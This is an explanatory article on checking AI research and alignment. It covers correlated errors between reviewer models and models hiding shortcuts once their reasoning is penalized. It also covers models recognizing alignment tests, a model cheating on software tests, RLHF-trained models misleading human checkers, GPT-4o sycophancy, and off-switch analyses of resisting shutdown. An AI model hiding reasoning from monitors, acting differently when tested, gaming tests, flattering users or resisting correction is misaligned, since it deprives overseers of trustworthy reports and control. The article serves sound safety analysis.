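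In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original researchers, who knew the problems well, graded the resulting papers and firmly rejected both. The agents had done all of the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. A second model with different software failed in the same way.

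An automatic check that the code ran would probably have made these two projects look much better, but the authors could tell that working code had not answered the question. Two projects are a small sample, though, and researchers may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. A larger study could use graders who know the subject but have not written a paper on the question.

These results don't contradict METR's, because an assistant can double the pace of research while a person still chooses the questions and notices when an answer is worthless. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a companion article to the study by Kirgis and colleagues, points out that most tests of automated research cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results. METR's index has a similar limitation.

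### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

If research produces more code and results than people can read, a second model can review them. It will catch more of the first model's mistakes if it tends to make different ones.

Suppose a model introduces 100 errors while changing some training software. A reviewer that catches 90% of errors of every kind misses 10. But if half of the errors come from misconceptions that the reviewer shares, and it catches only 10% of those, it misses 45 of the shared errors and 5 of the others, or 50 in total. Adding more reviewers with the same misconceptions hardly helps, even if they are otherwise independent.

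| Number of reviewers | Errors left if all are independent | Errors left if half are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 1 | 41 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 36.5 |

A weaker reviewer with different misconceptions could help more. If it caught 60% of errors of every kind, it would miss 40 out of 100 on its own, and together with the first reviewer it would miss 20.

The problem can get worse over time. Of the 50 errors that the first reviewer missed, 45 were shared. If a successor learns from the approved changes and makes shared and ordinary errors in the same 9-to-1 ratio, the same reviewer will catch only 18% of them. The developers might not notice if they test the reviewer by planting ordinary errors, because it would still catch 90% of those.

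Real models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Accurate models agree a lot simply because they are both right. If two models are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of questions and both will choose the same wrong option on 1.3%. They should therefore agree on 65.3%. Goel and colleagues measure agreement beyond this level:

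(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 80% of questions, the result is 0.42. A result of 0 would mean they agree no more than their accuracy explains, and 1 would mean they agree completely. The full version also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

Using this measure, Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after an adjustment for accuracy. Like Kim and colleagues, they also found that the mistakes of more capable models tended to be more alike. The models most useful for research may therefore also be the least able to correct each other.

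A judge that favors models similar to itself could affect which successor a company chooses. Suppose two candidates each answer 80% of questions correctly. The judge accepts every correct answer, 90% of the errors it would also make, and 10% of other errors. If it would make half of the first candidate's errors and none of the second's, it will score the first at 90% and the second at 82%. The second candidate would have to be right about 89% of the time to match the first's score.

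### When training absorbs a check

A check can stop being independent once developers train on it. Google described an accidental example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning they write before answering, where a model may mention that it is taking a shortcut. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to this reasoning by mistake. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

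Anyone relying on the written reasoning would have missed about one in nine shortcuts before the penalty and more than one in three after it. The drop in openly discussed shortcuts would have looked like a great improvement. Google cited the episode to explain why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Developers can weaken a check without making it part of the reward if they retrain models until they pass it. Suppose a company trains 100 versions of a model, ten of which have a hidden flaw, and a monitor detects eight of those. If the company discards the eight, 92 versions pass and two of them are flawed, or 2.2%. If it instead keeps retraining the eight until they pass, it may remove the flaw from four and only hide it in the other four. All 100 versions then pass, including six with a flaw that the monitor can't detect.

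Models are also getting better at recognizing tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by giving it an opportunity to misbehave. A November study in METR's *Notes* compared 19 alignment tests with 36 ability tests and found that recent models increasingly tell the two apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap.

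If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, passing tests is much weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Suppose a badly behaved model misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't recognize. If it recognizes none, its chance of passing 20 in a row is about one in a million. If it recognizes 96% of tests and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 2% of tests overall and has a 67% chance of passing all 20. Assuming that a well-behaved model always passes, 20 passes would then multiply the odds that a model is well behaved by only 1.5. Multiplying those odds by 100 would take about 228 passes.

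A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would, so the institute's figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything. But more tests that the model recognizes can't establish that its behavior was unaffected, so developers need tests that look like ordinary use, or records of ordinary use.

Obvious misbehavior can be reassuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Sol cheated more than any other publicly available model METR had tested. METR was estimating the length of the tasks, in hours of human work, that Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR trusted neither figure. But because the cheating was so easy to see, METR thought it would probably have noticed more serious problems too.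 METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer problems, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

### What can correct a system's goals?

All these checks work only after somebody has decided what counts as success. Timing a program doesn't show whether speed matters more than readable code, and a Lean proof that a plan will achieve a goal doesn't show that the goal is worth achieving. In the eighteenth century David Hume observed that people often move from statements about what is to conclusions about what ought to be, without explaining how one follows from the other. No measurement or proof can supply that missing step by itself, so correcting a system's values has to start from something that people already care about.

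#### Human judgment

One position is that people should judge the system's behavior. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which behavior was better. A second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the system's reward. This works even for goals that nobody can define precisely, such as a good backflip.

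Human judgment becomes circular when the system controls what people see. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The human evaluators' idea of success was sound and came from outside the system, but the system had produced misleading evidence.

Persuasive text can have the same effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval and then had people check the models' answers under time pressure. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming problems. A person who relies on an AI's summary of a long experiment is in a similar position. Years of advice from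 an AI might also change what the person wants.

#### Written principles

People could instead write down what they value and have a model apply it. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had a model criticize and revise its own answers according to written principles, then trained it on the revised answers. The model also chose which of two answers better fit a principle, and the researchers used these choices to train the reward model for the next stage. The method needs far fewer human judgments, and anyone can read the principles and object to them.

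But a model applies even a principle from outside according to its own interpretation of the words. Suppose the principle is to choose the more honest answer, and the model doesn't count misleading omissions as dishonest. It will approve answers with such omissions, and its successor will learn to treat them as honest. Comparing a sample of the model's choices with those of people who judged the same cases without seeing its choices could expose the mistake, but using a second model trained on the first model's choices probably wouldn't.

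#### Observed consequences

A third position is that a system should learn from what happens when people use it. The consequences can reveal harms that neither the judges nor the people who wrote the principles expected. But someone has to decide which consequences to measure, and the system can influence the ones that are easiest to measure.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the signal that had kept flattery in check. The ratings came from real people, but they partly measured how much users enjoyed being flattered. The standard tests looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly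 off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and withdrew it within days.

Judgments, principles and consequences can correct one another. In this case, the testers' judgment was a better guide than the ratings. John Rawls described a similar process in ethics, called reflective equilibrium. People revise their principles when they conflict with firm judgments about particular cases, and revise their judgments when a convincing principle counts against them. The process is useful only while the sources can disagree. If the same AI drafts the principles, briefs the judges and chooses which consequences to report, agreement among the three sources is weak evidence that the AI's values are good.

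#### Willingness to be corrected

Even a sound correction is useless if the system resists it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models a robot that can act at once or let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that its action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. A person who always knows whether the action is good or bad would stop it only when it is bad, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The robot therefore does better by letting the person decide, because it is unsure what the person values.

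People make mistakes, however. If the person decides wrongly 10% of the time, and the robot thinks its action is good with probability p, then

value of acting = 20p − 10

value of waiting = 10p − 1

The two are equal when p is 0.9. Above that, the robot expects to do better by ignoring the person. That makes sense if its confidence is justified, but a robot with the wrong values might be just as confident. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) similarly shows that a system built to learn people's values may refuse to be switched off if its designers gave it mistaken assumptions about those values. A training process that rewarded a model for certainty about its goals could therefore remove its reason to accept correction without improving the goals.
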